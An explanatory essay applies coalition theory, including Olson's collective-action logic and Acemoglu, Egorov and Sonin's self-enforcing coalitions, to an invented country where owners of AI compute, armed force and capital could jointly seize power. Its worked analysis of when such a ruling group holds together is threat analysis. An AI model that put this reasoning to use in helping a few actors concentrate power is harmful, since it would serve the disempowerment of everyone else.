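# When a small group of powerful actors can hold together: coalition theory and AI-enabled concentration of power

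## The question and the terms it needs

Coalition theory is the part of game theory that studies which groups form, how their members divide what they gain, and whether the groups last. Economists and political scientists have used it to study cartels, customs unions, environmental treaties and political parties. It is also relevant to a newer worry that a few people who control advanced AI could run a country without needing anyone else's consent.

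In an invented country, one company owns most of the computing capacity, one general commands most of the armed force, and one investor controls most of the capital. The country produces 100 units of income a year. These three receive 10 each, and everyone else shares the other 70. Together, but not alone, the three could shut everyone else out of decisions and take 60 units between them. Total output would fall to 80, because people who have lost their say and most of their income work less and resist more.

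The case is a caricature, though one part of it has a rough real-world counterpart. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies compete with one another and none commands an army, so the figure is evidence of concentrated resources but not of a coalition.

### Why AI raised the question

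Rulers and owners have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Anyone running something so large has had to persuade a workforce that the undertaking is good, or at least tolerable. Leaders also depend, more personally, on the people just below them. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have relied on officers, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could depose them. Heads of companies have similarly relied on boards and executives.

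Automated labour, meaning work that AI systems and robots do instead of people, may reduce a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. If machines can police, administer and do research, a ruler has less reason to keep officers and officials content, and ordinary people lose some of the leverage that their work and military service give them. The result would be power concentration, which means that fewer people have to consent to major decisions.

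AI may not lead to an extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that competition could put strong AI in many hands, and argues that most people who are powerful today have an interest in preventing such concentration, since they might lose out to their rivals. The second argument assumes that rivals would block each other. They could also make a deal, and whether it held would depend on their incentives.

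### Three questions that look like one

The company, the general and the investor may not act together even if each would gain from it. Whether joint action beats acting alone is a separate question from whether the members can agree on how to divide the gains, and from whether each will keep to that division once the group has won.

In the invented country, the three would gain by acting together, because they would have 60 between them instead of 30. Agreeing on how to divide it is harder. Each member needs at least 10 to be no worse off than now, which leaves 30 to argue over. Because the plan needs all three, any one of them could demand up to 40 without making the other two worse off than they are now. Even if they agree on a division, the general will still have the army afterwards and could use it to take more than the agreed share.

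In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) similarly separated bargaining over an agreement between states from enforcing it. There are nearly always several possible treaties that every party would prefer to no treaty, but the parties rank them differently, so they have to bargain before there is anything to enforce. Fearon complained that scholars kept using a model of enforcement as if it were a model of bargaining.

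He also found that easing one of the two problems can worsen the other. If members expect to deal with one another for a long time, the threat of later retaliation does more to deter cheating. But the terms will also last longer, so each member has more reason to hold out for better ones. Suppose an equal split gives each member 20 a year, and each loses 10 if agreement is delayed by a year. A member who holds out for a year to get one extra unit annually will lose more than it gains if the arrangement lasts five years, but will come out ahead if it lasts thirty. This assumes that the others give in and that later years count at full value.

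### The vocabulary

In this literature, a game is any situation in which an actor's best choice depends on what others will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of kicking a person down a hill, which is a game because the person, unlike a rock, may dodge or kick back. A payoff is a number for how highly a player ranks an outcome. If only the order matters, the payoffs for someone who prefers pickles to onions could be 2 and 1, or 7,326 and 12.6. The sizes of the numbers also matter when chance is involved, as when a general weighs a one-in-three chance of taking everything. Payoffs can include safety, status and a wish to keep one's word, as well as money.

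An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching sides alone, and the same is true of everyone driving on the right. Two players out of three might still gain by changing their strategies together, so we need further tests to judge whether a group is stable.

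A coalition is a set of actors who agree to choose and carry out a joint course of action, which is roughly the definition in the economist Debraj Ray's *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* (2007). Neighbours who share a car to work are a coalition in this sense. A winning coalition has enough power to impose its will on the rest. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a winning coalition. In the invented country, a winning coalition requires all three powerful actors.

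Agreements can be binding, like a lease that a court will enforce, or non-binding, like two friends' agreement to split the driving on holiday. Ray describes a line of theory for each. The first assumes that people will honour an agreement and studies how they reach it. The second looks for the strategies that sustain an agreement when nothing binds the parties to it. His book follows the first line, though he acknowledges that the assumption often fails. It seems especially doubtful for a ruling group. Like members of an illegal cartel, who cannot sue a member who cheats, three people who have taken over the courts have no independent court to enforce their agreement.

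That leaves them exposed to what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that would leave everyone better off fails because someone will later have both the reason and the power to break it. The standard example comes from Thomas Hobbes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it with houses. I promise to help build your house if you first help build mine. Once mine is finished, I can save myself the work by breaking the promise. You foresee this and refuse to help, so neither house gets built. If you do help and I cheat you, I have to fear that you will take my house, so I may strike first. Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to punish anyone who breaks a promise, but a coalition that controls the government cannot use that remedy on itself.

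Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how much this can explain. Fighting costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that both prefer. Say two members quarrel over 60 units, each has an even chance of winning, and a fight would cost each of them 5. Each can expect 25 from fighting, and any split that gives both more than 25 is better for both. Why would they ever fight, then? Fearon defends two main answers. They may have private information about their own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, which wrecks the bargaining. Or they may find a good split and be unable to trust each other to keep it. (He allows a third possibility, that the prize cannot be split at all, but finds it less convincing, since people can usually pay each other compensation.)

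The last term is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a period later. Someone who values 100 next year as much as 90 today has a δ of 0.9, and a more patient person has a higher δ.

### Two payoff tables

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two people for a robbery but can prove only a car theft. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. If both confess, each serves five. If we score freedom as 4, two years as 3, five years as 2 and ten years as 0, we get this table, with your payoff first in each cell.

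| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You confess** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If your partner stays silent, you get 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If your partner confesses, you get 2 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is better either way, and your partner can reason the same way, so you both confess and get 2 (five years each) when you could both have had 3 (two years each). Talking beforehand doesn't help, because neither of you can enforce a promise to stay silent. Choosing one after the other doesn't help either, because a partner who has watched you stay silent still prefers 4 to 3, and you know that before you choose.

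The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses these payoffs.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here nobody gains by cheating a loyal partner, because hunting stag together yields 4 and hunting hares yields only 3. But if your partner hunts hares, you should too, so the table has two equilibria, and the hunters may end up in the poorer one out of caution. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, hunting stag is the better choice only when you think the chance that your partner will do the same is above three in four. If the hunt needs three people, and you treat the other two's choices as independent, you have to be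 about 87 per cent sure of each.

Cooperation is best for the group in both tables, but that isn't enough to predict the outcome of either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, and more trust doesn't make it one, because a player who is sure their partner will stay silent can go free by defecting. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and trust is all the players need to reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think the stag hunt is the better model of cooperation that is difficult but possible, because a true prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative solution.

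Both tables may fit the company, the general and the investor, at different times. Before they win, they are in a stag hunt, because none of them can succeed without the others and the main fear is that somebody will lose their nerve. After they win, the payoffs become those of a prisoner's dilemma if the general can take everything from two partners who have kept their word. The betrayed partner then gets 0, less than the 2 that comes from mutual distrust. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls someone a foul-dealer if their defection leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. An investor who expects the payoffs to change this way has a reason not to join the coalition.

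The payoffs in both tables are fixed before play starts, so the players cannot bargain over shares. The tables are therefore relevant to whether players keep an agreement, but hardly to how they reach one.

### Optimal, stable and desirable

An outcome is optimal for the members if no other available outcome would give them more. It is stable if nobody with the power to upset it would gain by doing so. Whether it is desirable depends on how it affects everyone, including people outside the group. The takeover in the invented country raises the three members' combined income from 30 to 60, and it could last for decades. It also cuts everyone else's combined income from 70 to 20, so the country's total income falls by a fifth.

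The takeover wastes so much that a better bargain ought to be possible. If the outsiders gave the three 65 a year not to take over and kept 35 for themselves, everyone would be better off than under the takeover. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people with full information who can make binding agreements will always find such a bargain. Ray disputes this. He argues that negotiation is itself a contest, even when agreements are binding, and that some of the actors can form a coalition along the way and profit from an inefficient situation. Without binding agreements, a bargain looks even less likely, because millions of outsiders would have to organise an offer and the three would have to believe that the payments would continue after they gave up the threat of a takeover.

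Still, outsiders do not always gain when a coalition fails. The public may well be pleased when two robbers betray each other, but when a general and a company fall out over control of a country, soldiers and citizens are likely to suffer much of the harm.

### Notation

In the later calculations, n is the number of members, s is a member's share of the joint gains (here the 60 units a year), and p is the chance that a member's betrayal succeeds. If the gains are divided equally, s is 1/n, or one third for three members. If the general thinks there is a 40% chance that the army would follow him against his partners, his p is 0.4.

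The fourth term, δ, reflects both how much a member values future payoffs and how likely the group is to last. A fixed chance that the dealing will end works just like interest on future payoffs, as John Nash noted in comments on an early prisoner's dilemma experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a member values a unit received next year at 0.95 of a unit now, and sees a 5 per cent chance each year that the group will collapse and pay nothing more, then δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

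One unit a year, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). That is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 2 when δ is 0.5. A share s of the joint gains, held for as long as the group lasts, is worth s/(1 − δ) times one year's gains. The general gets a third of 60 units a year and has a δ of 0.9, so loyalty is worth 200 units to him. Whether that keeps him loyal depends on p, how much he could take, and what his partners could do to him if he failed.

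## Why small groups act together more easily than large ones

The company, the general and the investor would each gain from a takeover, but preparing one takes money and effort, and each may prefer to leave both to the other two. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of groups on this problem. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that self-interested people in a large group will usually do nothing for its common aim, even if they all agree on the aim and would gain from reaching it, and that small groups have a better chance. Many social scientists had assumed that a group with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person would.

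### When one member will pay for everybody

Olson's theory is about collective goods, which are benefits that members of a group cannot keep from one another once someone provides them. If an industry wins a tariff, every company in it can charge more, including those that didn't pay for the lobbying.

A member will pay for a collective good alone if their own gain exceeds its whole cost. If the good is worth 100 to the group and costs 25, any member who gets more than a quarter of that value has a reason to buy it for everybody.

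| Member | Share of the gain | Gain | Gain minus cost, if this member pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of three | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Second of three | 30% | 30 | 5 |
| Third of three | 20% | 20 | −5 |
| Any one of 1,000 equal members | 0.1% | 0.1 | −24.9 |

The 1,000 members have as much to gain between them as the three do. If each put in 0.025, they would cover the cost and each get back four times what they paid. But one missing contribution in a thousand makes almost no difference, so each member does better by keeping the 0.025 and enjoying what the others pay for. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with 1,000 players. With equal shares and the same cost of 25, any member of a group of three would pay the full cost alone, since each gains 33, but in a group of five nobody would, since each gains only 20.

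Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain even by paying the full cost alone. The five equal members are not a privileged group, but each can see whether the others are paying and stop paying if they don't, which gives all of them a reason to keep contributing. Olson called this kind of group intermediate and thought that theory couldn't predict whether it would succeed. He called a group like the 1,000 latent, meaning that it is so large that nobody notices whether any particular member helps.

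Some large groups do act together. Olson argued that they do so by using selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on what each person does. When a union wins higher wages, every worker in the firm benefits, so the raise gives no one a special reason to join. Compulsory membership gives workers that reason, and Olson concluded that most unions could not survive without some form of it.

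### Why the largest member pays most, and why it may wait

A group can often choose how much of a good to buy. Suppose the first 25 spent buys benefits worth 100, a second 25 adds 60, and a third adds 30. The three members together should spend all 75, because even the last 25 adds benefits worth 30. But the member who gets half the gain will stop after two payments, since the third would bring in only 15 for that member. The other two have even less reason to make the third payment.

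The largest member therefore gets 80, pays 50 and is left with 30. The second member gets 48 and the third gets 32, and neither pays anything. So the member with the most at stake ends up with the least. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it might help explain why large countries seemed to pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The largest member could threaten to stop paying unless the others helped. But if they still refused, it would be left with nothing instead of 30, so the others have reason to doubt the threat.

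A member may also hold back in the hope that somebody else will pay. In the earlier example of a single purchase that costs 25, the first two members might decide at the same time whether to pay. If both pay, the second payment achieves nothing. Each cell lists the first member's payoff first.

| | Second member pays | Second member waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First member pays** | 25, 5 | 25, 30 |
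| **First member waits** | 50, 5 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one member pays and the other waits, and each member prefers the one in which the other pays. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. The first member pays with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/2, because those odds leave each indifferent between paying and waiting. The probability that neither pays is therefore 5/12, although either would gain by paying alone.

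Olson mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but doubted that the members of a privileged group would keep making the mistake forever. That is reassuring if the good will still be available later, but a group with only one chance to act may miss it.

The takeover in the invented country is harder still because it needs all three actors, so any of them can hold out for a larger share. Olson discussed the same difficulty among companies that collude to raise prices. A small group at least has fewer members who can hold out.

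### Does size itself matter?

Olson offered some evidence that small groups get more done. The sociologist John James had found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while the others averaged 14. This evidence is weak because managers who want a decision will probably appoint a small committee, so the figures may only show that managers believe small groups get more done.

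Critics found a more basic problem, which the example of the 1,000 members also has. The example fixes the value of the good at 100 and divides it among more and more people. This is reasonable for money or government posts, but many benefits don't shrink when more people enjoy them. If the good were worth 50 to each member regardless of the group's size, any one of the 1,000 would gain by paying the 25 alone.

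*Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (Chamberlin, 1974) is an early source for this distinction. As a group grows, each member may contribute less, but the total contribution can still rise if the benefit is public, meaning that one member's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. If members must divide the benefit, the total falls. Olson had seen that a large group might get a little of a very cheap good this way, but he thought such cases trivial because the things large groups want usually cost far more than any one member would pay.

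*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) rejects the general claim that larger groups are less likely to act. If a good costs about the same however many people benefit, a larger group has the advantage, because it is more likely to include a few people with enough money and interest to provide it. Among millions of outsiders, a handful might pay for a newspaper or a court case that helps all of them. However, in models by Oliver and her colleagues, if each further contribution adds less than the one before, the group raises the most when its least interested members contribute first. The most interested members therefore have a reason to hold back.

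A larger group can do better even when its members must divide the prize. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models several groups competing for influence and finds that the result depends on how quickly effort becomes harder to give. Suppose a group doubles in size, so that each member stands to win half as much, and rival groups do not react. If the burden of one more hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, each member gives half as much as before and the total stays the same. If the burden rises with the square of those hours, each member gives about 71 per cent as much and the total rises by about 41 per cent. If it rises more slowly than in proportion, the larger group does worse unless enough of the prize is public.

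Esteban and Ray expect lobbies that spend money, on tax cuts for example, to be small and narrow, and lobbies of poorer people, who mostly give time, to be large. There are only 24 hours in a day, so each extra hour of campaigning is harder to give than the last. Money doesn't become harder to give in the same way for someone who can borrow freely. If Esteban and Ray are right, Olson's argument applies much better to the company and the investor than to the people they would rule.

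Experiments have also tested the effect of group size alone. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 experiments with 1,908 people in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, players divided tokens between a private account, which paid them one cent per token, and a group account. In most of the experiments, each token in the group account paid every member, including the giver, either 0.3 or 0.75 cents. At the lower rate, giving a token costs the giver a net 0.7 cents and pays out a total of 1.2 cents in a group of four and 30 cents in a group of 100.

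The groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than the groups of 4 and 10, although a selfish player should give nothing in a group of any size. The stakes were low, since most of the players were students earning at most three extra points on a course grade, and only six of the experiments used groups of 100. Giving also did far more good in the larger groups, which may have encouraged people to give. But the design is useful because it kept each member's return the same as the group grew. In earlier experiments, Isaac and Walker had let that return fall in groups of 10, and people in them contributed less than people in groups of 4.

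This evidence suggests that large groups have more trouble acting together mainly because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and that the number of members itself matters much less. A ruling coalition that divides income and offices among its members would have this problem as it grew.

### How the rich protect what they own

The very rich are few and have a lot to lose, so on Olson's reasoning they should find it fairly easy to act together, though they don't always need to. In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argued that the very rich have in common the need to defend their wealth. He distinguished the defence of property, against people who would seize it, from the defence of income, mainly against taxes. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) draws on Winters to make the point that oligarchies can emerge even under democratic institutions.

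How much the rich have to cooperate depends on who defends their property. In what Winters called a warring oligarchy, each rich person keeps an armed force and mostly looks after himself. In a ruling oligarchy, the rich still have their own forces but govern jointly, so they have to cooperate. This is the closest match to the coalition in the invented country. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler controls the force and protects the others' property for as long as it suits him. In a civil oligarchy, a state with courts and police protects property under the law, and the rich can disarm.

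In Olson's terms, a state of the last kind supplies the collective good of secure property and makes all its taxpayers pay for it. The rich still have to worry about taxes. A lower top tax rate would be a collective good for them, and they might lobby for it together. But a tax lawyer saves money only for the client who pays, so hiring one requires no cooperation. The investor in the invented country could therefore stay very rich without joining a coalition. Joining one would mean giving up the protection of the courts and depending on a partner who has an army.

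A few people can end up with most of the power without cooperating. In Papazyan's model, rivals separately build up lobbying capacity, connections or armed force, which improve their chances in conflicts over resources. Closely matched rivals push each other to build more, while those who fall far behind give up. When N rivals are equally strong, the gain from a little more power is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two rivals, 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred. In a large society of equals, each person gains so little from keeping up that equality eventually breaks down. But the model doesn't include alliances, so it doesn't show whether the few who remain powerful would hold together.

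### Why outsiders find it harder

The economist Vilfredo Pareto, whom Esteban and Ray quote, imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. That person would work hard to get it passed, while the thousand would hardly resist, since each would lose only one franc.

That doesn't quite fit the invented country. The takeover cuts the outsiders' combined income from 70 units to 20, a loss of 50, while the three members gain only 30. The average outsider loses more than two thirds of their income, which anyone would take seriously. But if there are a million outsiders, one person's resistance hardly changes the outcome, and anyone who stays at home will share in the benefits if the others succeed.

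Large groups are also harder to organise. Olson included in this the work of finding people, communicating with them, bargaining over who does what, and running the resulting organisation. Three people can do most of this in a room, but a million people need to belong already to an organisation, such as a union, that has done this work for another purpose.

Some people would willingly act, but only if enough others did, which puts them in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, each of three hunters had to be about 87 per cent sure that each of the others would take part. With 1,000 hunters and the same payoffs, each would have to be about 99.97 per cent sure. This overstates the problem because real resistance rarely needs everybody, but people still have to guess how many others will join.

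Large numbers can still help a group. Esteban and Ray observe that if smaller groups were always stronger, it would be hard to explain why rulers have long tried to divide their opponents. Outsiders mostly contribute time and effort, and a thousand people can give an hour each more easily than one person can give a thousand hours.

### Helping to win and staying loyal afterwards

Olson's theory covers whether people will contribute to a common aim, but not whether they will turn against one another once they have achieved it. That question hardly arises with an ordinary collective good. A company that benefits from a tariff gains nothing by driving another company out of the lobby that won it, and would usually welcome more members to share the cost.

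Control of a country's income is different, because whatever one member takes, another cannot have. Olson called such goods exclusive. His main example was a high price that several companies maintain by limiting their sales. Each company needs the others to cooperate but would also like them to leave the market. He noted that such a group can still increase its total gain, and he left aside struggles over a fixed amount, in which one side can gain only what another loses. After a successful takeover, dividing the 60 units is such a struggle.

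The small size that helps members act together also gives them more reason to turn on one another. If three members share an income of 60 equally and two of them remove the third, each remaining member's income rises by half, from 20 to 30. In a coalition of 1,000 equal members, removing one would raise everyone else's income by about 0.1 per cent.

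## Which coalitions survive when members cannot bind themselves

Suppose the takeover in the invented country has succeeded, and any two of the three winners can now overrule the third. Whether two of them will do so depends partly on whether the three can make binding promises. The older theory of coalitions assumes they can, but even then no division of the 60 units is stable, because some two winners could always get more by overruling the third.

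### Dividing 100 by majority vote

Suppose three players, A, B and C, divide 100 by majority vote, and a court enforces any agreement between two of them. A and B agree to take 50 each. C, who would get nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40. A can then offer C 50, which beats 40, and the bidding continues. An equal three-way split doesn't end it, because any two players can drop the third and take 50 each instead of 33.

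No other division is stable either. At least one player must get more than nothing, so the other two have less than 100 between them. Those two are a majority, so they can take the whole 100 and both be better off. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving, and in this game it is empty. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, uses the same example and takes an empty core to mean strong instability.

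Suppose each player spends half the year with each possible partner. Each of the three pairs then collects half of 100, for a total of 150. All three players together have only 100, so they can't give everyone as much as the pairs would. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley separately proved in the 1960s that this test applies generally. If players can transfer payoffs like money, the core contains at least one division exactly when the whole group can collect at least as much as it would under any such time-sharing arrangement. If a pair could secure only 60, the pairs would collect 90 in total, and an equal split of 100 would be safe because it gives any two players about 67.

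The three actors in the invented country pass this test before the takeover and fail it afterwards. While the plan still needs all three, no pair can get more than the 20 it has now, so every division that gives each member at least 10 is in the core. Each actor is a veto player, meaning that no coalition can win without it. *The Core*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, illustrates the effect of vetoes with four parties dividing $100 million. Under majority rule, the core is empty. If the rule requires 80 per cent of the votes, parties A and B become indispensable, and any division of the whole sum between them is in the core. The other two parties get nothing, because A and B need only one of them and can turn to the other if the first demands a share.

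People don't always keep bidding as the theory predicts. Szopa (2014), in *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem*, found in an experiment on a related bargaining game with different payoffs that three-way deals were the most likely result even when the core was empty. Perhaps players stop bidding once a split looks fair.

### Coalitions no larger than they need to be

The political scientist William Riker predicted in 1962 that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger", as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*. If five equal members divide 100 units by majority vote, three of them can take about 33 each. Adding a fourth would cut each share to 25 without making the victory any surer.

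Riker derived the principle for games in which one side gains only what the other loses, members can pay one another, and everyone is rational and fully informed. The words "as they believe" allow for cases where information is poor and a coalition might take in an extra member as insurance. Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, took up a weak point in the derivation, which is that a coalition's total winnings do not determine what each member wins. If the fourth member settles for 1 unit, the other three lose only a third of a unit each and have little reason to object.

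The principle also assumes that the three winners will keep their agreement. If they can't bind themselves, two of them can remove the third, just as the three removed the other two. The stronger of the remaining two can then remove the weaker. A member who expects this may prefer to keep the original group of five intact.

### The model without binding promises

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, built a model on that kind of foresight. Each person in it has a number representing their power, which we can think of as guns, money or followers. Powers add, so people with powers of 3 and 4 have 7 if they act together.

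A subgroup is winning if it has more than a fraction α of its group's total power, where α is at least one half and less than one. A winning subgroup can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors can then repeat the process among themselves, with α now applying to the power that remains. They stop when no winning subgroup wants to remove the rest.

Everyone would rather be in the final coalition than out of it, and people prefer coalitions in which they have a larger share of the total power. In the simplest case, a coalition divides its income in proportion to power. Someone with power 4 then gets a third of the income in a coalition whose total power is 12, and 57 per cent in one whose total is 7. So everyone wants weak partners, as long as the coalition is still strong enough to win.

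The model then puts four axioms on the coalition that ends up ruling. First, there must be one, and all its members must come from the original group. Second, if it is smaller than that group, it must have been strong enough to remove the others. Third, it must be self-enforcing, which means that if its members were the whole society, they would all stay. Fourth, if several coalitions meet these conditions, the one with the least total power rules. Any two winning coalitions share at least one member, because each has more than half the power. The shared members prefer the weaker coalition, and the stronger one can't win without them.

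These axioms give a procedure we can carry out by hand. A single person is always self-enforcing, since there is nobody to remove. We then take groups of two, then of three, and so on. For each group, we list the smaller groups inside it that are both winning and self-enforcing. If there are any, the weakest of them removes everyone else; otherwise, the whole group is self-enforcing. Each step relies only on smaller groups we have already judged, so the procedure is not circular. It gives one answer for each distribution of power, except where there are exact ties.

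The economists also modeled the problem as a game in which members propose removals and vote on them. Its subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every player's plan is still worth following at any point the game could reach, produce the same ruling coalitions as the axioms. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of this work, shows that the ruling coalition is also the core of a related game. The endless bidding in the three-player game stops once players ignore offers from groups that would break up as soon as they had won.

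### Four groups worked by hand

In these examples α is one half, so a subgroup needs more than half the power.

In a coalition of two members with powers 3 and 4, the second has four sevenths of the power and is self-enforcing alone, so the second removes the first. Likewise, the stronger member removes the weaker whenever two members have unequal power.

The investor in the invented country now has a power of 3, the company 4 and the general 5. The total is 12, so nobody can win alone, but any two can win together.

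| Pair that removes the third member | Its power out of 12 | Who goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Investor and company | 7 | Investor |
| Investor and general | 8 | Investor |
| Company and general | 9 | Company |

The weaker member of any pair refuses to help remove the third member because it would be removed next. No pair is self-enforcing, so all three stay, and each is protected by the distrust between the other two. If they divide the 60 units in proportion to power, the investor gets 15, the company 20 and the general 25, all more than the 10 they each started with.

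That protection would fail if the general's power were 8, because he would then have more than the other two combined and would remove them both. An investor deciding whether to join this takeover should therefore ask whether the general would be stronger than the other two together.

If a fourth member with power 10 joins, perhaps a chief of the secret police, the total rises to 22 and a subgroup needs more than 11 to win. The police chief can't win alone, so he needs allies. But any one or two of the others have at most 9 between them, so he could remove them afterwards. They know this and refuse to join him. The original three have 12 and, as already shown, are self-enforcing, so they remove him even though he is the strongest of the four.

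Suppose four members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three strongest will remove the weakest. The total is 23, so a subgroup needs at least 12 to prevail. The three weakest members have 13 between them, but the member with 7 would hold more than half of that and would remove the other two. The member with 10 would dominate any pair in the same way, and also the groups {2, 4, 10} and {2, 7, 10}. In the group {4, 7, 10}, however, the total is 21, and the strongest member has just under half. This group is therefore self-enforcing, like the three in the invented country, and it removes the member with 2. The strongest member's share of power rises from 43 to 48 per cent.

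### Why groups of 3, 7 and 15 last

When members have nearly but not exactly equal power, the procedure gives a regular pattern. A single person is stable, but a pair is not. A group of three is stable because any two members who expelled the third would then break up themselves. Groups of four and five are unstable because three of their members form a majority that is stable on its own. A group of six is also unstable, since the slight differences in power give some groups of three just over half the total.

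A group of seven holds together. Any four members could outvote the other three, but three of the four would then remove the strongest. The strongest foresees this and refuses to join, so the plan has only three votes out of seven. A group of five or six would also shrink to three, so it can't recruit enough support either. By the same reasoning, groups of eight to fourteen shrink to seven, and fifteen is the next stable size. Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, because that is the smallest number in which the previous stable group is no longer a majority.

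Riker's principle predicts four winners among seven equals, while this model predicts that all seven will stay. With five near-equals, both predict a coalition of three, but this model also predicts that it will be the three weakest, because each of them does better with weaker partners.

The pattern changes when members are exactly equal rather than nearly equal. For exact equals, as on a committee with one vote each, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, find that the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Neither of two exact equals can remove the other, so any two of three can safely remove the third. Seven exact equals would shrink to four, but if their powers differ by a fraction of a per cent, all seven stay. Theorists usually dismiss exact ties as coincidences, which seems reasonable for armies and fortunes but less so for votes. Nobody in a real junta could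 measure power finely enough to know whether its members were exactly or only nearly equal.

### Why one more member, or one fewer, breaks the group

Under majority rule, a self-enforcing group stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses one member. When someone joins, either the old group or the newcomer has more than half the combined power. Both are self-enforcing on their own, so the stronger one removes the other, as happened to the police chief.

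Losing a member is no safer. If three members were self-enforcing after a fourth left, the original four couldn't have been, because the three (or the fourth alone, if stronger) would already have removed the rest. So when a member of a stable coalition dies or retires, at least one more is removed, unless only one person is left or the survivors are exactly tied. A coalition might respond by appointing a successor with about the same power as the member it lost.

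A higher threshold makes removal harder, and a high enough one keeps more members in. Below that level, the result changes irregularly as the threshold rises. These are the results for the investor (3), the company (4) and the general (5).

| A subgroup needs more than | Members who remain |
|---|---|
| 50% of the power | Investor, company and general |
| 58% | Investor and company |
| 60% | Company and general |
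| 65% | Investor and general |
| 70% | Company and general |
| 80% | Investor, company and general |

A rule that protects partners from each other can also make it safe for them to remove someone else. If the threshold for removal is 50 per cent, the investor won't help the company remove the general, because the company would then remove the investor. If the threshold is 58 per cent, the company couldn't do that, since it would have only 57 per cent of the pair's power. The investor can then safely join the company, and the two remove the general with just over 58 per cent of the total power.

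### Stalin's colleagues

Acemoglu and his co-authors illustrated the model with the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. In Egorov and Sonin's retelling, Joseph Stalin has a power of 20, the security chief Lavrenty Beria 10, Nikita Khrushchev 3, Georgy Malenkov 4 and Nikolai Bulganin 5, for a total of 42.

Stalin has 20 units of power and the other four have 22 between them, so together they could remove him. But the three weakest would then remove Beria, as they removed the police chief in the earlier example, so Beria won't help. Nor will anyone join Stalin in a purge, because those left would have at most 19 against his 20, and he could then remove them too. All five therefore stay until Stalin dies, and then the three weakest remove Beria. Stalin died in March 1953. His colleagues arrested Beria that June and had him shot in December.

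The illustration explains how one death can bring down a second man, although nobody has changed his mind or gained any power. The economists chose the numbers afterwards to fit a story they already knew, so it doesn't test the model. With the other powers fixed, any figure for Beria between 8 and 11 gives the same sequence. At 7, however, Stalin would have removed everybody, and at 13 Beria would have ruled alone after Stalin's death. Giving Stalin less than half has some independent support. Egorov and Sonin cite historians of his last decade who concluded that even he couldn't act without first building a temporary coalition.

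Later events fit the model less well. It predicts that Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin would stay together, but Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955. In June 1957 most of the top leadership, including Malenkov and Bulganin, tried to oust Khrushchev, and the party's much larger Central Committee overruled them. By the following spring Khrushchev led both the party and the government. Either his power had grown since 1953, or people outside the small committee had power that the five numbers did not include.

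### Patience, disarmament and taking turns

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that juntas, the small groups that rule together after a coup, tend to give way to a single ruler. The three economists tested his argument in a sequel by modeling a junta whose members receive income every year and may try to remove one another at any time. They found that Tullock was right about members who care little about future income. Patient members stop removing one another earlier, once the remaining group is self-enforcing. That group is never weaker than the smallest coalition that could win if agreements were binding, and it is often larger.

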